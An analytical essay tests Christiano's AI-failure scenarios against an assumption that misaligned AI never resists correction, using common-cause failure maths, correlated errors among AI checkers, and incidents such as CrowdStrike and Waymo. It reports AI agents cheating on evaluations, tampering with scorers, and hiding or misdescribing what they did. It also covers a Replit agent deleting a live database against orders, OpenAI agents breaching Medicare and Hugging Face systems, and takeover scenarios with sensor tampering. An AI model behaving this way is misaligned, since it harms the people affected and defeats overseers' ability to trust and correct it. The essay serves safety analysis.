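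Under the strong version of the no-resistance assumption, an adviser would not conceal a fraud to escape retraining. But the burglary system hid nothing, and anybody could have looked up where it moved patrols. A factory system may also produce flattering accounts simply because training rewarded them. Asking the system directly might not help either, since training has shaped its answers to please the people who rate them.

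The story assumes that alignment is somewhat harder than Christiano expects and that society handles AI more competently than he expects, and he doesn't offer it as a forecast. In the story, the world goes from slightly strange to completely transformed in about three years. He thinks a much slower transition would be significantly less frightening, because people would have more time to solve the problems.

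### When systems guard their own sensors

At the violent end of the 2021 story, machines insert security flaws into sensors, disrupt communications and destroy some sensors outright, too fast for anyone to detect. They seize data centres, replace the records there with permanent good news, and stop or kill people who would try to intervene. Every reading is perfect from then on, but humanity is dead or powerless.

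This stage depends on resistance, because the machines defend false readings against people who want to restore the true ones. Even the weak version rules out fighting people who order a stop. Under the strong version, a system might still tamper with a sensor to get a good reading, but it wouldn't guard the sensor afterwards. An engineer who found the damage could repair it, and the system would have no reason to harm the engineer.

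Christiano takes a milder step of the same kind in his 2019 account, where he writes that millions of systems with simple goals would eventually oppose large-scale attempts to fix the problem. Assuming that misaligned systems never resist correction removes the AI systems' opposition, but companies and voters who were doing well might still oppose such attempts.

Without these steps, the story ends earlier. People are richer and healthier by every measure they have, but they don't understand the machines around them, and conditions may be getting worse in some way that no instrument records. They could still shut everything down at this point, and they are frightened enough to consider it. They hold back largely because a country that stopped alone would fall behind its military rivals. That reason concerns the consequences of stopping, so it would apply even to a fault that everybody understood.

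### Would people notice?

Societies have a long record of catching bad measures, and critics of Christiano's argument expect much the same to happen with AI. They think people will try it on everything, discover where it goes wrong and stop using it there. The mathematician George Dantzig did this with the simplex algorithm, a method he invented in the late 1940s for finding the best solution to problems with many constraints. He later used it to plan his own diet, intending to eat whatever the computer recommended. The first diet included 500 gallons of vinegar. Dantzig removed vinegar from the list of foods, and the next diet included 200 bouillon cubes a day. After a few more attempts, he stopped using the computer to plan his meals.

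Dantzig had two advantages that people in Christiano's story lack. He could see at a glance that the diet was absurd, and the computer could only recommend it, so he could find the mistake before anyone drank the vinegar. When an AI system acts on its own plans, a fault may show only in its consequences, and people may not recognise those either.

Critics also argue that AI systems will do different jobs and so monitor one another. An automated newspaper, for example, would have reason to report that an automated factory was poisoning a river. This is a good objection. Christiano answers that the monitoring systems would also be optimizing for something measurable, but that only partly meets the objection, because a newspaper optimized for readership has different blind spots from a factory optimized for output. For a fault to last, all the monitoring systems would have to miss it. That seems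 unlikely for a poisoned river, and more likely for a slow change that nobody knows how to describe.

Clarke (2020), in *Clarifying "What failure looks like"*, suggests that faults will be harder to find than they were in human institutions. People who tamper with a measure tend to get caught, as eventually happened with CompStat, but today's machine learning systems are hard to interpret. Rohin Shah replied in a comment that such systems are much easier to interpret than the people they replace. Another commenter answered that anyone can ask a newspaper editor why a story is on the front page, but it's much harder to find out why Facebook's algorithm showed someone a particular post.

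Detecting manipulation can take ingenuity even in human institutions. Eckhouse points out that researchers who suspect manipulated crime figures see only the altered data. She gets around this by comparing figures for rape with those for other violent crimes. Departments can reclassify a reported rape as "unfounded", meaning that they have concluded it didn't happen, but they can't do this with other violent crimes, so the comparison can expose manipulation. Such a comparison requires someone who understands how the institution keeps its records, and in Christiano's story fewer and fewer people do.

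A more fundamental objection is that any system clever enough to deceive a whole society about crime would also understand what people mean by "prevent crime", so it's unclear why it would pursue the crude measure instead. Christiano replies that the system may understand what it is doing, but the people who select it don't. They keep whichever system scores best, and a system that pursues the score will score at least as well as one that pursues what they meant. He accepts that training might instead produce systems that pursue what people meant, which would solve the problem. As with Cotra's story about Alex, the disagreement is about what training teaches.

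### What current models do

Current AI systems often take shortcuts to a good score, and the rate varies widely between models. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published results for 20 models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that rates ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

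Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, crossing a boundary, and reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. In one of Faisal's examples, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion. The agent did what the instruction literally asked and didn't resist anyone, but it harmed the other team.

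The spread between models is encouraging because it suggests developers can do a lot about the problem. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* quotes a similar conclusion from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), that cheating depends substantially on training techniques and not just on raw capability.

AISI asked models to find a hidden piece of text by hacking, within set limits. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, each model made 475 runs. GPT-5.4 broke the limits in 14.1% of them and Claude 4.7 Opus in 9.1%. When AISI asked the models about this afterwards, they didn't consistently admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. They often presented the action as allowed. AISI thinks this may sometimes have been a genuine misunderstanding,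 which even the strong version of the assumption allows.

An experiment by the security company Dreadnode closely resembles the burglary example. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models a set of hacking tasks under three sets of instructions and audited 1,518 records of what they did. When the instructions didn't warn against cheating, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1% honestly. Cheating had looked rare in earlier audits. In one, the US standards agency NIST found it in 0.3% of the records it checked.

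Kouremetis then told the models to solve the tasks legitimately, and finally listed the forbidden methods and threatened the models with failure. The overall cheating rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5%, although the warnings increased cheating in four models. When models still cheated, they searched the web less and probed the test's own infrastructure more, so someone who checked only for web searches would have overestimated how well the instructions worked.

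A system can also behave better while reporting less reliably on its work. When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and a sister model, Sol, in November 2026, it found that they took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks. But in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in OpenAI's coding tool substantially reduced these omissions. A manager who counted only improper actions would have seen an improvement and had less reason to check for unreported obstacles.

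In October 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models' abilities were limited, but it wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Christiano's argument depends most on people noticing problems, and METR's doubt is a warning that a company may fail to notice them even when it is actively looking.

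Still, people discovered every one of these faults, usually by reading detailed records of what the models had done. There is strong evidence that systems drift towards the measure and that their own accounts are a poor check. The evidence doesn't yet suggest that people will lose the ability to detect these faults, which depends on whether the records stay readable as the tasks get harder.

### Would the loss be permanent?

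A society that pursues the wrong measures could be unjust, wasteful and sad without being an existential catastrophe. Clarke notes that Part I doesn't describe AI systems directly causing human extinction. The scenario would be existential only if it ended in lock-in, a state that people can't or won't reverse.

Defenders have two replies. Christiano argues that people would eventually lose any real ability to influence where their society is going, which, if permanent, is an existential catastrophe even if everyone is comfortable. Others reply that extreme optimisation wouldn't leave people comfortable. Donald Hobson, commenting on Clarke's post, argued that almost any simple measure, pushed hard enough, leads to a world nothing like the present one. An AI that must reduce crime might start with education and end by rewiring people's brains to make them law-abiding. But people would have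 many chances to object before that happened, and a system that never resists correction would stop when they did.

Clarke's post and Shah's summary of it identify five things that could make the situation permanent:

- Competition makes it costly for any one company or government to stop using the systems.
- People who profit from the systems block regulation.
- It is genuinely unclear whether the systems are doing more harm than good.
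- Society comes to depend on them.
- The systems themselves oppose attempts to fix them.

The no-resistance assumption removes only the last of these, but it may be the most important. Shah expects dependence and opposition to matter most, and Christiano has since said he regards misaligned power-seeking as the main way the problem would get locked in. If he is right, the assumption removes most of what makes Part I permanent.

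Competition, profit and dependence can keep a harmful arrangement going even if the AI systems involved never resist correction. Clarke compares this to the spread of farming, which arguably made human life much worse but lasted because it was so productive and because people lost the skills of hunting and gathering. But these three causes would operate just as well if everyone knew exactly what was wrong, so they don't depend on a bad measure.

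A bad measure adds uncertainty about whether anything needs correcting. Shah gives an example from present-day policing, where a biased algorithm might bring less crime and lower costs than biased human officers. He isn't sure which people would choose on reflection. A society facing thousands of such choices, with nearly every indicator rising, could go on for a long time without deciding that anything was wrong. But the uncertainty would last forever only if it survived every future investigation, scandal and change of government, any of which could lead to an order that the systems would obey. It is more likely to do permanent damage by lasting until some other harm is irreversible.

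The argument is therefore *weakened* under both versions of the assumption, especially the strong one. The claim that people could be badly wrong about how well their AI systems are serving them hardly depends on resistance, but the claim that they could never recover from the mistake mostly does, unless stopping the systems would be too disruptive or some of the damage is irreversible.

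## Many systems failing at once

Part II of *What failure looks like* starts in the world of Part I, where AI systems run much of the economy and people judge them by results. Some of these systems seek influence, and they behave well because that gets them more of it. Then a crisis, such as a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack, causes a few automated systems to fail. Their failures make the crisis worse and put other systems in situations unlike any in their training, so those fail too. Frightened people also make mistakes. By the time the failures stop, humanity has permanently lost control.

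The story combines a motive, the pursuit of influence, with a cascade, in which one failure sets off others. Assuming that misaligned systems never resist correction affects the two very differently.

### The motive and the cascade

Christiano argues, much as Cotra does in her story about Alex, that a system that wants influence will please its trainers to get it, so training won't remove that motive. But training changes systems gradually, so a system might pick up roughly the right goals before it is sophisticated enough to gain anything by faking them. Christiano doesn't know how often influence-seekers would appear, but he finds it very plausible that they would by default.

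An influence-seeker that misbehaves early loses its influence when people replace it. But once society depends so heavily on automation that it couldn't recover if many systems failed together, an influence-seeker can expect more influence after such a catastrophe than it would get by continuing to behave well. *Threat Model Literature Review* therefore takes "failure" to mean that a system deliberately does something people don't want, not that it makes a mistake in unfamiliar conditions. Christiano's own description of the cascade could include both kinds of failure.

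A system that never resists correction has little reason to fail deliberately, because it gains almost nothing from a catastrophe unless nobody is left to switch it off. Christiano says the key difference between his scenario and an ordinary accident is that powerful influence-seeking systems remain afterwards and people probably can't get rid of them. If those systems never resist correction, people could still remove them. He also describes a quieter version, in which military leaders find that their automated forces ignore an order. Under the same assumption, the leaders could still shut the forces down.

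Failures can spread from one system to another without any system intending it. Suppose each system that fails causes *r* others to fail, on average. If *r* is 0.5, a single failure leads to about two failures in total, and if *r* is 0.9, it leads to about ten. If *r* is above 1, the failures can keep spreading until few systems are left to affect. Running the same AI model everywhere raises *r*, because the systems next to a failed one have the same weaknesses. It also allows one event to cause many failures at once, before any of them has spread.

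*Threat Model Literature Review* objects that Christiano doesn't specify which systems are automated or how they go wrong, which makes it hard to judge how likely the cascade is. Reliability engineers have studied a simpler version of this question for decades, and their methods give a rough idea of how much shared weaknesses matter.

### What three checks are worth

Suppose a water company has three AI models check every change to the software that controls its chlorine dosing. Each model misses 1 dangerous change in 100. If the misses are independent, all three will miss only 1 dangerous change in a million.

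The three models' failures probably aren't independent. *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures* (2022), a study of digital control systems in nuclear power plants, explains that a common-cause failure combines a cause of failure with a "coupling factor" that exposes several components to that cause. For the water company, the cause might be an unusual way of writing a unit of measurement, and the coupling factor might be that all three models learned from the same textbooks.

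The standard way to allow for this is to split each component's failures into two parts. A share β comes from causes that make every component fail together, and the rest is independent. With *n* checks that each fail with probability *p*, the chance that all of them fail is about

βp + ((1 − β)p)ⁿ

For the water company, *p* is 0.01 and *n* is 3. If β is 0.1, the first term is 0.001 and the second is less than a millionth, so all three models miss about 1 dangerous change in 1,000. That is a thousand times the rate if the models failed independently, and ten times the rate for two fully independent checks, which would both miss 1 in 10,000.

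| Share of failures common to all (β) | All three checks fail | All ten checks fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100 billion billion |
| 1% | about 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 50% | 1 in 200 | 1 in 200 |

Extra checks reduce only the second term. Once shared failures account for most of the risk, adding a hundred more models of the same kind would make the company hardly any safer. To reduce the risk further, it has to make each check better or make the checks less alike.

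*Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026) gives typical β values of 1% to 10% for well-designed redundant equipment, and notes that β is higher when components share their environment, design or maintenance. Copies of one AI model always share a design and usually get their updates from the same company.

### Why AI models make the same mistakes

Copies of a model have identical weights, the numbers set in training that determine how it responds. Their answers still vary because models usually choose their words with some randomness. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) separates this variation from the errors that every copy makes. When copies of one small model estimated quantities as a team, their deviations from the team's average were almost uncorrelated. Adding copies therefore evens out the random variation but doesn't correct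 the errors they share.

Using different models helped surprisingly little. The errors in single answers from two different models had a correlation of 0.591. If the errors in *n* answers all have a correlation of ρ with one another, averaging the answers is equivalent to averaging about n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. Thirty answers from different models were therefore equivalent to about 1.65 independent answers, and even an unlimited number would be equivalent to only 1.69. Mistakes in the answer key explained little of the correlation.

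*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) points out that AI companies train their models on overlapping public text, build on the same base models or copy one another's outputs, and test against the same benchmarks. A gap in the public text can therefore become a gap in every model, and if the shared benchmarks don't test for that gap, they won't reveal it in any of them.

The largest measurements come from multiple-choice tests. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 questions from one leaderboard and 349 models on about 12,000 questions from another. For each pair of models, it looked only at questions both got wrong, because accurate models agree on most questions simply by being right. On the first leaderboard, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed randomly among the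 wrong answers. On the second, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even when different companies had built them.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a different measure. Two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions by chance. Their measure, CAPA, subtracts this chance agreement and divides what is left by the most it could have been:

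CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

It also treats two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for each model's confidence. A score of 0 means two models agree no more than unrelated models of the same accuracy would. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with other developers' models in the same group. The more capable groups had clearly higher scores. Question difficulty explained little of the increase.

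These studies used multiple-choice questions and models that are now old. A more recent test, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. Voting missed correct answers that some models gave because the models that were wrong tended to agree with one another.

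### When one model checks another

Companies increasingly use AI models to review other models' work, and shared errors do the most harm there. Kim and colleagues had models grade other models' answers. Each grader overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have given the same one. Goel and colleagues found that all nine graders they tested favoured models that made similar mistakes to their own, even after controlling for accuracy. For example, one of Alibaba's Qwen models gave a smaller Qwen model 71% and one of Meta's Llama models 67%, although the Llama model had done better on the multiple-choice version of the questions, scoring 51% to the small Qwen model's 41%.

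Suppose a coding model introduces a dangerous flaw in 1 change out of 100, and a checking model misses 1 flaw in 20. If their errors are independent, a flaw gets through in 1 change out of 2,000. Now suppose the checker shares a blind spot with the coding model, so it always misses 40% of the flaws, and it still misses 1 in 20 of the others. A flaw then gets through in about 1 change out of 230. Neither model has hidden anything or disobeyed anyone, so the strong version of the assumption doesn't reduce this risk.

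A recent result suggests that leading models can check one another better than the exam results imply. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) used Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 to check whether AI agents had met a list of requirements. The three models had similar overall scores, but on average their errors overlapped by only 16% on research tasks and 21% on coding tasks.

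Part of the difference may come from the kinds of errors the models make. On coding tasks, GPT-5.4 was too strict and often treated optional conditions as requirements, while Gemini and Claude were more lenient and sometimes overlooked missing steps. A strict checker and a lenient one will rarely make the same mistake. But false alarms only waste time, while overlooked steps let faults through. Safety therefore depends on how often the checkers overlook the same step, which the overall overlap doesn't measure.

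None of these numbers can replace β in the formula. The 60% figure, for example, is how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, not how often both are wrong. The measurements do show that β is well above zero for many tasks, and that coming from different companies is weak evidence that two models fail independently.

### A quick withdrawal and a slow repair

At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent an update to the Windows computers it protects, and they began to crash. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) records that the company withdrew the update 78 minutes later. By then, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CrowdStrike Shares How a Rapid Response Content Update Caused Global Outage*, the fault had affected 8.5 million devices and disrupted airlines, banks, media companies and hospitals. The faulty file contained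 settings rather than an AI model, but the incident shows how one mistake can get past several checks.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crashes to a new type of threat detection that the company added in February 2024. It was supposed to compare 21 pieces of information, but the software on customers' computers supplied only 20. Testers didn't notice because every test allowed anything in the 21st position, so the software never tried to read it. The first four live uses avoided the problem in the same way. An automated validator checked the July update, but it was designed on the assumption that all 21 pieces would be available. That update was the first to look for something specific in the 21st position, so the software tried to read information that didn't exist, and Windows crashed.

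CrowdStrike had several layers of testing, but against this fault they gave little more protection than a single layer would have. The common-cause formula predicts this when β is close to 100%, as it was for any mistake involving the 21st position.

People noticed the crashes, found the file responsible and withdrew it in little more than an hour. Repairing the damage took far longer. CrowdStrike's *Tech Alert Windows crashes related to Falcon Sensor* (2024) offered a workaround for computers that kept crashing before they could receive the corrected file. People had to apply this workaround one machine at a time. About 99% of the computers were back online by 29 July, ten days after the update.

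No computer resisted the repair, but the fault had cut off the route by which the correction would have reached them. This is a serious weakness in any plan that relies on sending an order to stop, because even a perfectly obedient AI system can't follow an order it doesn't receive.

### Robotaxis that made the same mistake twice

Waymo's driverless cars are a closer match to the AI case, because they all run similar driving software and meet the same road conditions. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with the US road safety regulator, describes six times in April 2026 that cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into freeway construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made some changes. On 18 May, seven of its cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones into lanes with construction under way. The software had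 either failed to recognise the construction zone or given too much weight to avoiding other hazards.

Waymo restricted freeway driving again, updated the whole fleet between 16 and 29 June, and began to resume freeway rides on 25 June. The new software was supposed to recognise construction zones more reliably and slow down near them. But ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026) reports that three cars drove into another freeway construction zone on 5 November. The next day, a car tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. Nobody had been hurt and no car had hit anything, but on 11 November California banned Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, and the company paused freeway rides in every city that had them.

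In *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, Rivers (2026) reports that Waymo recorded eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. The recall covered all 4,488 of its vehicles. At the end of November, Waymo's only remedy was to keep them off freeways.

In this case people noticed the fault every time. They had more trouble understanding it, since the June update didn't fix it. They were also slow to decide, which left time for the three incidents on 9 November. Carrying out the decision was easy because Waymo owns the cars and could restrict them all, and there was almost nothing to repair.

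The fault was also rare. In May, Waymo said that its cars passed through construction zones more than 10,000 times a day, according to Fox Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns*. That figure includes other roads besides freeways, but it helps explain why tests might miss the problem. A rare fault can still affect several cars on the same day, because an unusual road layout can cause the same error in every car that reaches it.

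### From a bad week to a permanent loss

Both incidents were recoverable, for reasons that had little to do with whether the technology resisted correction. After the CrowdStrike update, technicians could still travel to the broken computers, look up instructions and use machines that hadn't crashed. Mac and Linux computers were unaffected. Waymo's passengers could take slower roads.

A shared failure is much more dangerous when repairing one system depends on others that have also failed. Suppose one AI model runs a region's power grid, phone network and fuel depots, and during a freak storm it misreads the sensors and shuts down all three. If only the grid had failed, engineers could have restarted it in two days. Now they can't phone one another, and they can't refuel their vans because the depots need electricity to pump fuel. The model would accept any order they gave it, but they have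 to reach the control rooms to give one.

The outcome then depends on whether the region's reserves last until the repairs are finished. If hospitals and water plants have fuel for five days, people will have a frightening week if the repairs take four days, but many may die if they take ten. Even in that case, other regions would send generators, fuel and engineers, and the region would recover.

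For the loss to be existential, outside help would have to be unavailable almost everywhere, and the survivors would have to be permanently unable to rebuild. Christiano's "period of heightened vulnerability" makes the first part easier to imagine. If countries are already at war, for example, they may have used up their reserves and be unwilling to help each other. But in his account, survivors can never rebuild because the influence-seeking systems stay in control after the disaster, not because of this vulnerability. If those systems didn't resist, people could switch off the faulty ones, go back to older versions and use whatever still worked to speed up the recovery.

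Something else therefore has to make the loss permanent. The failing systems might do irreversible harm before anyone can retrain or stop them, or people might have relied on them for so long that nobody remembers how to do the work by hand. In either case, simultaneous failure makes the harm much larger but doesn't itself make recovery impossible.

### Can staging, diversity and fallbacks prevent it?

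There is a good case that ordinary engineering can deal with what is left of the threat. The simplest precaution is to release updates in stages. If CrowdStrike had first sent its faulty file to 1% of the 8.5 million computers and waited to see what happened, the file would have crashed about 85,000 of them. The company already released its main software in stages, but it released files meant for quick responses to new threats, including the faulty one, all at once. It now releases those files in stages too, and lets customers choose when and where to install them.

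The strong version of the assumption makes staging more useful, because an influence-seeker wouldn't behave well during a trial just to avoid correction. But staging only catches faults that appear during the trial. The software that couldn't supply the 21st piece of information had gone through CrowdStrike's full release process in February, and it ran for almost five months before anything exposed the flaw. With AI systems, a war or a financial panic may expose a flaw, rather than an update, and nobody can make such an event reach 1% of systems first.

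Using diverse models works better against events like these, provided the models really do fail in different ways. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* cites an experiment by Ron and colleagues in which combining models made failures less correlated, but reliability improved less than half as much as it would have if the failures were independent. The result depended heavily on which models they combined. The paper recommends measuring the correlation directly, and again after every update.

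Checks that work in different ways may do better. A pressure valve that opens mechanically, for example, doesn't share any of a language model's blind spots. *Theoria* (2026) compared a system that checks an argument step by step with two AI judges that assess the argument as a whole. There were 15 problems on which at least one of the three made an error, but only two on which all three did. The sample is small, and a company that rejected everything any checker objected to would also reject more good work. Still, the result fits the formula, which implies that adding a different kind of check helps more than adding another copy of the same one.

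*Threat Model Literature Review* asks why governments wouldn't require people to stay in charge of military decisions and other strategic systems. This is a strong objection to the cascade argument, because a few essential services that don't depend on AI would limit the damage if everything else failed and give people somewhere to start rebuilding.

The main reply concerns incentives rather than engineering. Dung and Mai note that AI developers increasingly rely on several layers of protection, which help less if they tend to fail together. This correlation doesn't show in normal operation, while diversity and fallbacks cost money every day. Christiano expects people to understand the danger in general but struggle to say how large it is, making expensive precautions hard to justify before a clear warning. He adds that if people are good at fixing small failures, there may never be a medium-sized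 one to warn them.

Recent experience is somewhat more reassuring. CrowdStrike's failure was a medium-sized warning, and the company changed its procedures within weeks. California stopped Waymo's freeway service before anyone was hurt. But both faults were easy to see, and fixing them didn't require a whole industry to stop using the model it prefers.

Under the strong version of the assumption, Part II of Christiano's argument *falls* as he wrote it, because hostile systems no longer prevent recovery. The cascade argument is only *weakened*. A cascade could still cause an enormous disaster without any system resisting, but the argument needs another reason why people couldn't recover. Slightly more of the original argument survives under the weak version, since influence-seeking systems could hide their aims until a crisis and then make it worse. They would still stop when told to, but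 people would need a way to reach them that still worked during the crisis.

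## Irreversible harm before anyone can step in

An order to stop can't undo what a system has already done. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) warned about machines whose action is "so fast and irrevocable" that people lack the information to step in before it is complete. He argued that anyone who uses such a machine had better be quite sure its purpose is the one they really want.

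Wiener's warning applies even to machines that don't resist correction. A machine less intelligent than its operators can still work faster than they can follow, so they may understand what it did only long after it has finished. They are like a driver who reacts too late to avoid hitting a wall. Wiener was arguing against a popular belief that people can always interfere with a machine because they built it.

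An off switch is useful only to someone who knows when to press it. Wiener illustrates this with locomotor ataxia, a condition in which a patient's muscles may work perfectly but give no sense of the body's position, so the patient can't stand up. In another example, a factory set to make as many bottles as possible bankrupts its owner before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. The factory doesn't have to be especially fast to ruin him, because he finds out even more slowly that nobody wants the bottles.

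### The low-stakes condition

In 2021, Christiano described when people can safely let a system learn from its mistakes. He calls a situation "low-stakes" if a few decisions can't matter much on their own, so people care only about the system's average behaviour over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the system.

Christiano wanted to separate the problem of giving a system a good objective from the problem of preventing it from ever doing something terrible in an unfamiliar situation. If the stakes are low enough, the second problem mostly disappears. The system may behave badly for a while when conditions change, but people can retrain it on what happened, and the total harm will still be small.

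His definition uses three quantities:

- **ρ** (the Greek letter rho) is the most that one decision can cost, measured as the difference in value between the best and worst choices the system could make.
- **k** is the number of decisions before retraining takes effect. By decision *t* + *k*, the system has learned from everything up to decision *t*.
- **T** is the total number of decisions.

To measure ρ, Christiano supposes that the system behaves perfectly after the decision, so ρ includes any lasting harm from that decision. If an assistant emails a password to a stranger, ρ has to include the harm from everything the stranger could do with it, even if the assistant never makes another mistake.

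The target is to keep the system's total loss, compared with an aligned system, to at most a constant times ρk√T. Four times as many decisions then allow only twice the total loss, so the average loss per decision halves. If the system runs for long enough, its average performance gets arbitrarily close to that of an aligned system.

### Why the loss can grow so slowly

The argument begins by splitting the total loss into one piece per decision. Imagine a series of histories. In the first, an aligned system makes every decision. In the second, the real system makes the first decision and the aligned system makes the rest. In the third, the real system makes the first two, and so on until it makes them all. Each history differs from the next only in who makes one decision, so the gap between them is at most ρ. Let Uₜ(y) be the expected value of choosing y at step t and behaving perfectly afterwards,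 let yₜ be the real system's choice, and let y*ₜ be the aligned system's choice. Then:

total loss = sum over all t of [Uₜ(y*ₜ) − Uₜ(yₜ)]

This alone shows only that the loss can't exceed ρT, the loss from making the worst possible choice every time. The bound improves because the system learns. Suppose k is 1 and training adjusts the system by a step of size s after each decision. The system takes longer to reach good behaviour when the steps are small, which adds about ρ/s to the loss. When they are large, it overreacts to the latest example, which adds about ρs per decision, or ρsT in total. The sum is smallest when s is 1/√T, where it equals 2ρ√T.

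A longer delay in feedback increases the loss. One way to handle this is to rotate among k separate learners, so that each gets feedback on its last decision before making another. Each learner makes T/k decisions and loses about ρ√(T/k), so together they lose about ρ√(kT), which is well within Christiano's target.

The reasoning depends on two assumptions. First, people must be able to score the decisions. Christiano accepts that nobody can do this exactly, since some effects take years to appear. He settles for a system that does as well as an aligned one by people's best estimates. He also warns that a low-stakes world could still go badly wrong through thousands of small changes that nobody understands. In the city with the burglary system, retraining was quick but the scores were wrong.

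Second, the learning must converge on good behaviour. Mathematicians have proved the √T result for convex problems, which are shaped like a bowl, so every step downhill leads towards the bottom. Training a neural network isn't a convex problem. Christiano replies that failing to find the best possible network will hold back the aligned system as well as the faulty one, so the comparison between them may still work. But that requires an aligned system to be about as easy to find as a misaligned one. He considered the experiments he knew of broadly consistent with his view and said he would revise it if other experiments weren't.

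The low-stakes condition also rules out systems that can quickly corrupt their own training or seize control of resources. The no-resistance assumption helps with corrupted training, because a system that never resists correction won't sabotage its training to avoid being changed. But the assumption puts no limit on ρ.

### Cheap mistakes and unaffordable ones

Suppose a shop's refund agent can lose at most $100 per decision and makes 10,000 decisions before retraining takes effect. A controller at a chemical plant can cause a $1 billion accident with one decision, but engineers can retrain it before it makes another.

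| | Refund agent | Plant controller |
|---|---|---|
| Most that one decision can cost (ρ) | $100 | $1 billion |
| Decisions before retraining takes effect (k) | 10,000 | 1 |
| Most it can lose before then (ρk) | $1 million | $1 billion |

The plant controller gets its corrections 10,000 times sooner, yet it can do a thousand times as much damage before the first one. The shop can also halve its maximum loss by retraining the agent twice as often. If somebody notices after 500 bad refunds and the agent obeys an order to stop, the shop loses no more than $50,000.

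The plant's owner can't do the same, because k can't fall below 1. A system has to make a decision before anybody can learn from the result, so even with perfect obedience and instant retraining, the owner could still lose ρ. The formula gives a low average loss over many decisions, but if the company is worth $500 million, one bad decision can bankrupt it before it makes that many.

Even for the refund agent, the promise applies only in the long run. Christiano's target is stricter than the obvious limit of ρT only when T exceeds k², which here is 100 million refunds. After 10 billion refunds, the target would allow an average loss of about $10 per refund, and the tighter formula for learners in rotation would allow about 10 cents.

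If many copies of a model make the same mistake at once, their losses must be added together, so a mistake that would be tolerable from one copy can become intolerable. Also, k measures only the delay before training takes effect, and even frequent retraining can't correct a bad decision that nobody notices.

### From the act to the repair

Three incidents show how long it can take to notice and repair damage. In July 2025 the investor Jason Lemkin was building an app with a coding agent made by the company Replit when the agent deleted his live database in seconds. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives. The agent told Lemkin that he couldn't recover the data by rolling the database back to an earlier version, but he tried anyway and it worked.

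Lemkin had told the agent not to change anything, which was effectively an order to stop. An agent that obeyed every such order wouldn't have deleted the database that day, but it could have deleted it with one mistaken command on a day when it was allowed to make changes. The loss was small because an earlier version still existed, and Lemkin might have given up on restoring it if he had believed the agent.

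The second incident took much longer to come to light. Early on 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public data. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents that the government released in parliament, OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after looking back through billions of agent runs. It emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, on 10 September.

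The agency's security staff first saw the email almost 36 hours after it arrived. They started repairs while still checking the report, and confirmed the weakness on 15 September, 88 days after the breach. OpenAI found no evidence that its agent had accessed patient records, deleted data or kept access to the portal. SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese didn't believe, at that stage, that the agent had accessed personal information.

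In the third incident, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while OpenAI was testing their hacking ability. In *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, Forlini (2026) reports that the main part of the attack began on 8 July 2026 and that the attack peaked from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face detected the intrusion that week and announced it on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. An internal alert on 19 July led OpenAI to find evidence the following day that its own agents were responsible.

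So for several days, the company that knew about the attack couldn't switch off the models behind it, and OpenAI, which could, didn't know they were involved. Correction was straightforward once OpenAI found out. OpenAI (2026) reports that it deactivated the unreleased research model involved, encrypted it and restricted researchers' access to it.

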